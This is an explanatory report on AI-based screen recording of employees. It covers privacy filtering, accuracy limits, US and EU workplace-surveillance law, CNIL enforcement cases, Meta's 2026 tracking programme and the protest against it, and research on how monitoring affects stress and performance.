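|---|---|
| Is the user disclosing any new information? | Yes |
| What type of data is it? | Banking credentials and account information |
| Who is the primary subject of the data? | The professor |
| Who is the recipient? | An AI model |
| Should the data go to the model? | No |

The module blocks the update because the last answer is no, so GUM makes no statement based on it. A work email about a conference would pass.

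Shaikh and colleagues tested the module in the email study with 18 people, who skipped 7 of 180 statements (about 4%) because they violated their privacy preferences. None of the statements contained a credit card number, phone number or address. One participant, who had skipped two, was surprised that the software had named some of their friends, who had no say in whether they were named.

The 4% measures only the private material that got through. The researchers did not report how much harmless material the module blocked, so it is unclear how much the module reduces accuracy. The figure also came from email, and the five-day test on screens exposed a weakness in the method. One participant had viewed sensitive topics and discussed them with other people, and the module inferred that it could save those topics too. The participant wanted stricter standards than their own behaviour implied,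 and a way to audit the module. Someone who often writes to a union representative could have the same problem at work.

A vision-language model transcribes the screen before the Audit module checks the result, so a password on the screen reaches that model even when the module blocks it. This exposure is tolerable if the model runs on a machine the user controls, but much less so if an employer's supplier runs it.

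### Processing on the device, group reports and short retention

Processing on the user's own computer, as Shaikh and colleagues recommend, would keep raw images away from suppliers and advertisers. But in their studies, the models ran on the research team's servers because they were too large for an ordinary laptop. Smaller models fit but are less accurate. In tests by Cen and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 41% of profile attributes right, compared with 58% for the 72-billion-parameter version. A small model on the clerk's computer would probably also make more mistakes about the clerk's work. On a company laptop, local processing protects the clerk from the employer only if the employer can't open the images and receives only an agreed result.

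Reporting only group results removes most of the danger of a wrong conclusion about one person, and task mining loses little, since an analyst wants to know how the department enters invoices. Group reporting doesn't correct errors that affect the whole team, such as an idle timer that counts phone calls as breaks. In small groups, averages can also reveal one person's figures. Suppose five clerks average 20 minutes per invoice, one leaves, and the other four average 17. If they all handled the same number of invoices and nobody changed pace, the one who left averaged 32.

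Deleting screenshots early limits the damage from leaks and reuse. At one image every five minutes, a year of 220 working days produces about 21,000 images per worker, and keeping them for only one working week would leave 480. Any text that a model has extracted from the images should be deleted on the same schedule, or deleting the images achieves little. Software then can't follow tasks that last longer than the limit, such as an invoice that someone worked on last month and again this week. Early deletion can also hurt workers, as it would have removed the list of websites that helped Lanuszka. An employer could avoid this by letting workers keep a copy of their own records.

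### Pause buttons and opt-in

A pause button works only if people remember that the recorder is on. Two of the five people in the GUM screen study sometimes forgot within days, although they had volunteered and trusted the researchers. A pause also leaves a gap in the log. If an activity score counts the gap as idle time, pausing lowers the employee's score, so an employer that offers the button has to leave paused time out of the calculation.

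Some systems, including cotomi Act, record only after the user agrees. In a workplace, that agreement may not be freely given. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) explains that consent requested by an employer may be invalid under EU law because of the imbalance of power. Consent is more convincing when refusing has no consequences and managers can't see who refused.

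Giving employees a real choice about being recorded can also reduce accuracy, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. One GUM participant said they would never have installed the software without knowing and trusting the researcher. If the clerks with the most disputed invoices refuse, the company's picture of invoice work will be too simple. The clerk's consent also does not cover Marta or the staff at Brandt, so an opt-in scheme would still have to redact what they wrote.

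## Law and labour relations

Suppose the purchasing clerk's employer starts timing periods without input and counts the seven-minute call to Brandt as idle time. The clerk writes to Marta that the timer is unfair to people who handle disputed invoices, and suggests that the whole department complain. The timer has already changed the job, because phone calls now count against the clerk. The recorder has also captured the message, so a manager could find out who is behind the complaint before anyone makes it. If the firm later disciplines the clerk for idleness, its evidence will be a record that the clerk may never have seen.

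American law mostly lets employers record activity on their own computers but restricts recording that interferes with collective action. European law requires employers to justify the recording before it starts, and some European countries also give staff representatives a say.

### Recording company computers in the United States

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. It forbids intercepting others' electronic communications, but allows it if one party has consented. Employers usually obtain consent through a policy that staff accept when they join or log in. For stored messages, the Act exempts whoever provides the service, so a company can read email on its own servers. The Act doesn't require employers to show that they need the recordings or that a less intrusive method would fail.

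Courts have generally held that a message is intercepted only if it is captured during transmission. A program that photographs an email already open on the screen may therefore fall outside the ban on interception. But in *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed against the maker of a program that allegedly copied messages as people sent them. Private accounts have more protection. In 2008 a federal court in New York ruled that an employer had broken the law by opening a former employee's personal email using login details saved on a company computer.

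Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing, obtain an acknowledgement and display a notice at work. The penalty is $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The notice can be very general, such as a statement that the employer may monitor any use of its systems at any time. A firm with such a notice could probably start sending its screenshots to a vision-language model without telling staff. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

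More than a dozen states have introduced or passed laws on monitoring since 2022, according to HRD America's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls* (2026), and Maine now requires employers to notify workers before deploying surveillance. In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. Two other California bills, AB 1221 and AB 1331, dealt directly with workplace surveillance but did not reach the governor that year.

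Since January 2026, rules from California's privacy regulator have required larger businesses to assess the risks of using automated processing to infer a worker's ability, performance or reliability from systematic observation. An activity score makes this kind of inference, but the company carries out the assessment itself. In Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act and a bill to set up a task force on workplace surveillance were still proposals when HRD America listed them in 2026.

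### Protected collective action

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It leaves out supervisors, independent contractors and public employees. The clerk's message to Marta is probably protected because it proposes a joint complaint. If the clerk complained to a manager about their own idle time and spoke only for themselves, the Act probably would not apply. Staff at Meta cited the Act in 2026 on flyers opposing the company's recording of their computers.

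Employers may not punish protected action, and the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, limits how they may watch it. A 1986 decision, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NLRB General Counsel Pushes for "Vigorous Enforcement" of Employers' Use of Technology* (2022), allows an employer's "mere observation of open, public union activity" on or near its property. But an employer breaks the law if it installs monitoring in response to organising, searches existing recordings for signs of it, or gives staff the impression that it is doing so. If staff have a union, the employer may also have to bargain before introducing surveillance. The board ruled in 1997 that this duty covers hidden cameras.

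These rules depend heavily on the employer's intent, which is harder to establish when AI describes the recordings. A manager who searches transcripts for "union" is plainly looking for organising. But AI summaries of everyone's day might show that a clerk spent ten minutes drafting a complaint with colleagues, even if the manager never asked about organising. It is unclear whether the employer breaks the law merely by receiving such a summary.

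Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), wanted a legal test that depended less on the employer's motive. The general counsel decides which cases to prosecute, and the board's members decide the cases. Abruzzo's memo of 31 October 2022, GC 23-02, called for tougher enforcement of existing law and a new legal framework, as the NLRB announced at the time. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Following the recent regulatory trends*, the memo argued that close, constant electronic surveillance can "threaten employees' basic ability to exercise their rights". Morgan Lewis' *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management* (2022) quotes its concern that workers could no longer keep their organising confidential from the employer. Fisher Phillips' *NLRB General Counsel Announces Crack Down* mentions another concern, that AI software could use monitoring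 data to make automated decisions that discourage protected activity.

Under Abruzzo's test, the board would have presumed a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken as a whole, tended to keep a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could then have shown that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need. Even if that need outweighed the harm, the employer would normally have had to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information. Paretti, Henderson and Devlin warned in *NLRB General Counsel Calls for Board to Crack Down on Electronic Surveillance* that employers would increasingly have to justify these tools.

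The board did not adopt the test, and acting general counsel William Cowen withdrew the memo in February 2025. The Act and the older decisions remain in force, so spying on organisers is still illegal. The withdrawal ended the general counsel's support for treating constant monitoring as suspect in itself. HRD America's 2026 account tells employers that the board considers AI surveillance illegal if it interferes with organising, but does not mention the withdrawal.

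### Necessity and consent under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, requires an employer to have one of six legal grounds before it records anything about an identifiable worker. Consent is one, but the imbalance of power at work often makes it invalid. Relying on consent is also impractical, because the firm would have to stop recording any worker who withdrew it.

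Employers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest". They must have a real and lawful aim, the recording must be necessary for it, and the workers' interests must not outweigh it. Suppose the clerk's firm wants to know how long invoices take to process. The accounting system probably already records when each invoice was created and posted, so taking screenshots every five minutes would fail the necessity test unless the firm could explain what else it needed to learn.

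The French regulator CNIL is strict about monitoring employees' computers. Its *Tables Informatique & Libertés* (2025), a digest of its decisions, includes a November 2023 order to an unnamed company. The order treats constant screen sharing, keystroke loggers, counts of keystrokes and clicks, and screenshots at regular intervals as permanent and disproportionate surveillance, partly because they can capture private emails, chats and passwords. Employers may use these tools, at home or in the office, only in exceptional cases that they can justify by the nature of the task.

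The GDPR also lets workers check the records by asking for a copy of the data their employer holds on them, and the employer normally has a month to answer. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* recommends such requests and suggests that staff representatives also ask for the data protection impact assessment, in which an employer must analyse the risks of high-risk processing. US federal law has no general equivalent for private-sector workers, so a worker there may first see the records in a lawsuit.

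### The French fine for idle-time measurement

CNIL's €40,000 fine in December 2024 against the small French real estate company that used Time Doctor is a rare published case about software on office computers. CNIL inspected the company after complaints in 2022. The software ran on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*, and managers chose how often it took screenshots. According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company said that the measures lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally. Two cameras also recorded staff continuously, with sound, in work and rest areas, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fine was for the software.

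The company could dock pay for idle periods that an employee did not justify or make up. CNIL objected that employees recorded as idle may be in a meeting or on the phone, so the software could not reliably count working hours, the purpose the company had given for it. With the timer set at three minutes, the clerk could have lost seven minutes' pay for the call to Brandt.

CNIL also rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis for the software. It found that the company had not informed staff properly, had carried out no impact assessment and had let several people share an administrator account with access to the data. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of six articles. CNIL published the decision without the company's name, partly to alert other employees who might be in the same position, according to Privacy Laws & Business.

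The case did not involve AI analysis of the screenshots, but most of the reasoning would apply to it.

| Finding against the company | Consequence for software that interprets screens |
|---|---|
| Idle time did not reliably measure work | The same objection applies to any score that treats an unchanged screen as idleness. |
| Regular screenshots intruded on private life | The intrusion is greater, because a model turns the images into text that managers can search. |
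| Oral information was not enough | Staff would need written information about the inferences as well as the recording. |
| No impact assessment | An employer would almost certainly need one, since the software monitors employees systematically. |
| Shared administrator account | Access controls would have to cover transcripts and scores as well as images. |

Data protection law would still apply if an employer deleted each image once the model had described it, because reading the image already counts as processing personal data. Calling the product an assistant would not help either. According to the French hauliers' federation, FNTR (2025), when hauliers asked CNIL about cameras in lorry cabs, it answered that the name of a device matters little and that the important point is what it actually does.

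A better AI model would address only part of the reasoning. If the software combined screens with phone records to recognise the call to Brandt, the employer could dispute the finding on reliability, but it would still have to explain why it needed to watch everything the clerk did. A two-week sample taken to plan automation, with names removed and no consequences for individuals, would be easier to justify, because CNIL mainly objects to permanent or near-permanent surveillance.

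In an earlier case about more detailed measurement, CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in December 2023. Scanners recorded each item that workers handled, and one indicator flagged an error if a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one. Two others tracked pauses, one for those of ten minutes or more and one for those of one to ten minutes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock*. CNIL accepted that Amazon had an interest in preventing scanning errors, but objected that constant monitoring of individual tasks reveals too much about a worker's behaviour, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Software that lists every action on a screen monitors workers in a very similar way.

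CNIL also ruled that Amazon did not need to keep all of each worker's scanner data and indicators for 31 days, because weekly statistics would have been enough to assess the worker. The same reasoning applies easily to offices, where a monthly count of invoices could replace a month of screenshots. The rulings on pauses are less secure. Amazon, which had argued that fast deliveries required close tracking, challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Conventus Law points out that office workers may find automatic screenshots and idle alerts just as invasive, and an office employer would find it harder than Amazon to claim that it needs second-by-second data.

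Most employers who record screens are still unlikely to be fined. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the main subjects of the regulator's penalties in 2025, but the 16 organisations in that category had broken the rules on video surveillance.

### Performance monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2 February 2025 (CNIL, *Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026), adds duties that depend on an AI system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A system sold to score employees' activity for appraisals would count as high-risk.

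The vendor has to manage risks, check the data for bias and document the system. The employer has to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using the system, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

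These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set their start at 2 August 2026, the date RTÉ gives. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify EU digital rules, described in DWF's *Tech / Data* (2025). In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a new start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses of this kind.

Task mining may fall outside the high-risk category if it only describes how a department enters invoices, but adding names and using the results in appraisals would probably make it high-risk. RTÉ's article treats recording like Meta's as clearly high-risk, which is doubtful because a recorder that collects examples for training an AI agent is not necessarily intended to evaluate the people it records. The GDPR would still apply to the recordings.

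Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which include how a person types but not what they write. It would therefore be illegal for software to infer a clerk's frustration from the rhythm of their keystrokes, but the ban would not cover software that inferred it from the text of a message. That software would still have to comply with the GDPR and probably, from December 2027, with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

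The GDPR generally forbids decisions that seriously affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announces a fine of nearly €825 million on Uber in a case about automated decisions, more than the total of all fines CNIL imposed in 2025. An employer can avoid the GDPR prohibition by having a manager make the decision, but only if the manager actually reviews the case instead of simply approving the score.

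### Works councils

In Germany, the clerk's employer would also need the agreement of the works council, if the company has one. Employees can elect this body, which is separate from the unions, in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right to decide jointly with the employer on introducing and using technical devices "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted the phrase to include any device capable of such monitoring, so a task-mining recorder qualifies even if nobody plans to look at individuals.

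If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. The works council can't block a screen recorder forever, but it can go to court to stop an employer that installs one without involving the council. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, so the employer pays for one.

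The result is usually a written works agreement, which can specify what the software records, who may see it, when the company deletes it and whether managers may use it in disciplinary cases. A promise in the agreement not to use the clerk's invoice log to choose whom to make redundant would be binding. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case in December 2024 that works agreements must comply with the GDPR and that courts can review whether the processing they allow is necessary.

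French works councils have less power. An employer must consult the council and inform staff before introducing any system that monitors their activity, according to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025), but it can go ahead even if the council objects. The council can still cause delay. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's trial of new AI tools because the trial had started before the consultation was over.

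German workers have the strongest position of those described here, but only where a works council exists, and most small companies have none. American unions can bargain over monitoring, but most private-sector workers have no union.

### Security, billing and compliance

Employers often cite security as the reason for recording employees' computers. American law generally accepts this reason without proof, unless the monitoring looks like a response to workers organising. In the EU, security is a legitimate interest that the employer must weigh against workers' privacy. CNIL, the French data protection authority, has applied this rule to systems that filter staff internet traffic. According to Mondaq, it requires employers to document how they weighed the two, and it rejects the argument that the GDPR's general duty to keep data secure obliges them to install such systems.

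A real threat doesn't justify every method of surveillance. After thefts from its stockrooms in 2023, the Paris department store Samaritaine installed cameras disguised as smoke detectors that could also record sound. Employees found them, and CNIL fined the store €100,000 (CNIL, *Hidden cameras*, 2025). Flichy Grangé explains that the store could not show that the system was temporary and proportionate.

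In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the case of a company that had announced it would log the use of its systems, then installed software that recorded a web developer's every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The company dismissed the developer, who admitted to some private work in office hours. The court refused to consider the keystroke data because the company had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct when it started recording, and it upheld the ruling that the dismissal was invalid. Reach CPA, the Canadian firm that won its case with a time-tracking log, was already running the software when it became suspicious of a timesheet, so a German court might well have first asked why it was recording.

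Employers have a better reason to record work for billing than for general productivity, because a client who pays by the hour can reasonably ask for evidence. Billing justifies logging which client's file was open and for how long, but hardly justifies capturing the whole screen. An accountancy firm in the EU could therefore defend such a log much more easily than screenshots every five minutes.

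Compliance can be the strongest ground for monitoring, because the law requires some employers to keep records. EU investment firms must record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders, and American securities brokers must keep their business communications. Where a statute requires a record, the GDPR treats that obligation as a separate legal ground, so the employer doesn't have to rely on legitimate interest. The obligation covers only what the statute requires, so a bank that must keep a trader's messages to clients can't use that duty to justify counting the trader's keystrokes or recording the purchasing department's screens.

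## Meta's recording of employees' computer use

In spring 2026 Meta began recording how its American employees used their computers. US law did little to restrict this, so the outcome depended mainly on what staff and managers did. The dispute is unusually well documented because employees gave reporters memos, internal posts and a recording of a staff meeting. The employees quoted in the press mostly opposed the programme and often spoke anonymously, so the coverage is better evidence of what the objections were than of how many employees shared them.

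### The announcement and its purpose

A Meta research scientist announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on 21 April, in a memo posted to an internal channel for staff who build the company's AI models. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), software on US employees' computers would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and websites, and occasionally take screenshots. The memo said that Meta's models were poor at some things people do easily, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help by doing their normal work. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* adds that the programme also covered contingent workers, and that the approved applications included Gmail, Google Chat, a programming tool and Meta's own AI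 assistant.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. He also said safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not explain what the software would leave out.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a broader reason at a staff meeting on 30 April. In a leaked recording quoted by Common Dreams (2026), he said that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the people it could otherwise get to do such tasks. Almost anyone's clicks could teach a model to use a dropdown menu, so this argument makes sense only if the model also learns what the engineers decided to do, which requires the contents of their work.

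This fits poorly with another assurance from the company's leadership, quoted by Turner on the technology news site Digit: "Content is sort of stripped out as much as is possible." If Meta had stripped the content from the purchasing clerk's half-hour, the record would show that the clerk retyped a field but not that the change corrected two swapped digits. A model could still learn where to click from that record, but it couldn't learn how to correct an invoice.

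Meta was collecting examples for AI agents to imitate, and it did not announce any attempt to work out which tasks each employee did or how well. It has not published accuracy figures. The case is therefore evidence of how workers react to recording and how a large company looks after the data, but not of how accurately AI can recognise work.

### What employees objected to

Employees first objected that they could not refuse. A pop-up asked them to enable the tool, but when one employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the exchange and notes that employees could technically avoid the software by moving to Europe, where Meta did not install it. The employees' later *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* alleges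 that executives did have a selective opt-out. One employee told the BBC that many technical workers were open to improving Meta's models but were angry because the tracking "was forced on us, there was no consent" (BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*).

Employees also feared that the software would capture passwords, health information and details of their immigration status. Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email on a work computer. That advice did not help people who had already used their laptops for private matters. One employee wrote that they had opened tax and medical information on theirs, "as have many thousands of employees". Staff also asked how Meta would avoid recording the personal data of Facebook and Instagram users that appeared on their screens, which his advice did not address.

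A third complaint concerned the project's privacy review. Asked whether one had taken place, Bosworth said that the project had completed "the usual kind". The petitioners wrote that employees had asked for the reviews, including the one Meta requires before it processes data about its own staff, and that nobody had provided a completed one. Both accounts could be true if a review existed but staff could not see it. As reasons not to take the review on trust, the petitioners cited a €91 million fine that Ireland's data protection regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text, and an incident in March 2026 in which an employee followed an AI agent's wrong instructions and exposed sensitive user data.

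Many employees believed they were training their own replacements. In the week of the announcement, Meta confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. The cuts began on 20 May. The recordings can't have made those 8,000 people redundant, because Meta planned the cuts before it had a month of data. Fears about later cuts had a better basis. Bosworth had told staff that the company was building towards agents that "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, and Reuters reported that Meta was considering further large cuts later in the year. In May about 2,000 employees joined a new team that would build AI tools with the MCI data. According to Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, volunteers for the team were safe from that month's layoffs.

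### Posts, a petition and flyers

The protest began on Meta's internal forums. One employee told Bosworth that his "callousness" towards their concerns was itself concerning. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an engineer wrote in a widely shared note that taking training data from their screen without consent invaded their privacy and amounted to exploitation.

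The petition called on Meta not to collect keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content or similar data from employees, contractors or interns to train AI models, which went further than asking for an opt-out. Many people signed with their full names and job titles, although the company was about to decide whom to lay off. The petition had more than 1,000 signatures by about 20 May and more than 1,500 in early June. When Meta suspended the programme later that month, the BBC reported nearly 2,000 signatures, while a September report said there were more than 1,800.

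The petition's 1,800 signatures equalled about 2% of the 78,865 people Meta employed worldwide before the cuts. The share was presumably higher among American staff, the only ones whose computers Meta recorded. Some people who agreed with the petition may not have signed it because they wanted to protect their jobs, so the figure doesn't measure the share of staff who objected.

On 12 May employees left flyers in Meta's meeting rooms and on its vending machines and toilet paper dispensers, Reuters reported. The flyers had the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and an appeal to sign the petition. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, reported flyers in at least five US offices. The organisers cited the National Labor Relations Act on both the flyers and the petition. They put up flyers again on 20 May, the day the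 layoffs began.

### The union drive in Britain

In Britain, a group of Meta employees began recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. They named their website Leanin.uk, after the book by Meta's former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. Bansal interviewed a London employee who had changed their display name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and who believed that 500 members would be enough to win recognition. By mid-June the campaign had what this employee called "a good number of sign ups", and it next aimed to grow from hundreds to thousands.

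The British organising drive is weaker evidence of a reaction to screen recording than the petition, because Meta did not install the software on British computers. The London employee said that colleagues had long accepted the risk of layoffs in return for high pay, but became willing to organise when they also faced invasive monitoring, work on training AI models and disrespectful treatment. Monitoring may have been the deciding grievance for some, but the employee's account doesn't separate its effect from that of the others. Low morale among American staff is also hard to attribute to the recording. An employee told the BBC they had "never seen morale here so bad", but that spring Meta also cut a tenth of its jobs and reassigned about 7,000 people to AI work.

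### A wider net than Meta first described

On 29 May, Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling reported that internal documents showed the programme collected more than Meta had at first described. The approved list contained more than 200 applications and websites. Employees complained that the recorder made their home internet traffic jump, and that some had used up a month's data allowance within days.

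The programme also reached people outside the United States. In a Q&A for staff, Meta acknowledged that the tool would capture emails and chat messages sent to an American employee, wherever the sender was. Spokesperson Dave Arnold said that Meta had told its foreign staff about this, and that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. But Meta confirmed in the Q&A that the tool did capture content.

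According to the same document, Meta would "dissociate" the data from information identifying employees, and so would be unable to look up or delete any one person's records. This raised a legal problem for Europeans, because the GDPR lets people see data about them and have it deleted. The petition claimed similar rights for Meta's own staff under California law.

Kleanthi Sardeli, of the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that training an AI model on an employee's chat is incompatible with the purpose for which the employee wrote it. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". The GDPR applies to personal data even if a company did not set out to collect it, so this answer would probably not settle whether Meta complied. Paul and Sterling report no formal investigation, although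 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for one.

One employee made the most far-reaching claim after using Anthropic's Claude to examine the recorder's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave it access to code changes, the addresses of visited web pages, the times when a computer slept and woke, and anything copied to the clipboard. She also concluded that MCI stored this data unencrypted. She wrote in a post that so much data could support "a complete behavioral model" of how an office worker does a job. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same result. Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about its specific claims or say whether Meta had removed the post, which had disappeared. The repeated analyses give some support to her account of what was in the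 files. Her conclusion about what Meta could build from the data is speculation, although it is close to the aim Zuckerberg had described to staff a month earlier.

### Thirty minutes at a time

Meta made its first concessions in early June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, told staff in a memo that they could pause the recorder for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption. The memo did not include the criteria for exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Kasriel also said that the team had reduced how much the recorder drained laptop batteries, another common complaint. He remained confident in the privacy protections, which he said had gone through "several layers of risk review".

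WIRED gives scheduling a personal appointment as an example of when employees might pause the recorder, so the clerk could have paused it to book the dentist. The pause would have protected a private conversation less well. If the clerk had paused the recorder to write to Marta, Marta's computer would still have recorded the message when she opened it, unless she had paused hers too. Employees also had to recognise a sensitive moment in advance, but an email with private news can arrive at any time.

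Opponents wrote that, despite the change, they would keep demanding that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". One employee told the BBC that the pause was "just an attempt at damage control".

### The open tables

About two weeks later, an employee reported that anyone at Meta could open data the programme had collected. According to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026), Kasriel later told colleagues that the company discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but that the first fix did not hold and Meta had to restrict access further. According to a security notice on Monday 22 June, the exposure covered 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and searching very large datasets. WIRED saw documents that listed full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people and performance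 data" among the contents.

It is unclear how many people the tables covered or how long they had been open, though the recorder had been running for about two months. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe). Based on one employee's account, Quartz also lists personal tax and medical records among the exposed material. But in the comment Ticong quotes about such records, the employee describes only having opened them on a work computer, and Ticong found no confirmation that the exposed tables contained them.

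The performance data does not prove that Meta broke its promise not to use the recordings for appraisals, because the software could have captured a review as a manager wrote it in a recorded application. But Zuckerberg's assurance to staff in April that "no human is looking at or watching what people are doing" was worthless by June, because any of their colleagues could have looked at the data. Meta said it had no indication "at this time" that anyone had improperly accessed the data, but this is weak reassurance because it was still investigating.

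In an internal post on the Monday, Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. In April employees had mainly disputed whether a proper review existed. Even if a review sets adequate rules for a recording system, it can fail to protect anyone if nobody checks that the finished system follows them. The petition had warned in May of "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", but only in general terms. Meta found the fault in the access rights to its central data store, not in the unencrypted laptop files that the employee had described.

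Meta suspended the programme the same day, although a source told Reuters that collection had not yet stopped for every user. Kasriel said the company would switch it back on only once it was confident in its data protection controls.

### Whether the protest or the exposure stopped it

Meta made the June concessions before anyone had found the open tables, so the exposure can't explain them. Kasriel's memo attributed them to employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control over when the recorder ran. Bansal also thinks the pushback had some effect. The petition's effect is harder to separate from that of the more practical complaints, since a manager might have fixed the battery problem without any campaign. Reuters had also published its report on European data four days before Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reported the memo on 2 June.

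Meta kept recording everyone who did not pause the software or obtain an exemption, even after the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. It suspended the programme four days after discovering the exposure, which it gave as the reason. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) and *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) also attribute the suspension to the exposure.

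Still, the protest probably made it harder for Meta to fix the fault and keep recording. Staff had predicted a breach in writing. On the Monday, some reminded management of this on internal forums and others described the incident to reporters. WIRED's sources said that Meta had already marked the incident as closed, which suggests that the immediate fault was fixed. A company with no organised opposition might have left the recorder running at that point. Outsiders cannot test this, because no similar exposure happened while staff were content.

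By mid-September, Meta had neither cancelled nor restarted the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that participation would be optional if Meta brought it back. Optional participation would meet the demand for consent that Bosworth had refused in April, but not the petition's demand for an end to the collection. The protest and the exposure both came before the promise, so it is impossible to tell which of them led to it. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data it had collected.

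## How monitored workers respond

Meta's engineers could complain on internal forums and talk to reporters. Most monitored workers can't do either, so we know about their reactions mainly from research on electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Researchers have found that monitoring tends to make people slightly more stressed and, on average, no more productive.

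### Stress and output

In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis covering more than 23,000 people, including call-centre staff, office workers and police officers on patrol. According to Scientific American, they found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but every type of monitoring tended to increase stress.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of a larger 2022 analysis, covered 17,512 people in 73 samples. It found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of that size would mean that about 58% of the monitored half felt more stressed than the company's median employee, compared with about 42% of the others. Collecting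 data continuously made no clear difference, nor did tracking the person's body, location or private messages rather than the work itself. The correlation with overall performance was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. For the core tasks of a job it was 0.11, a modest positive link, but the 2022 analysis found no link with performance.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) got similar results from 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*.

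| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement counts for less than two independent results would.

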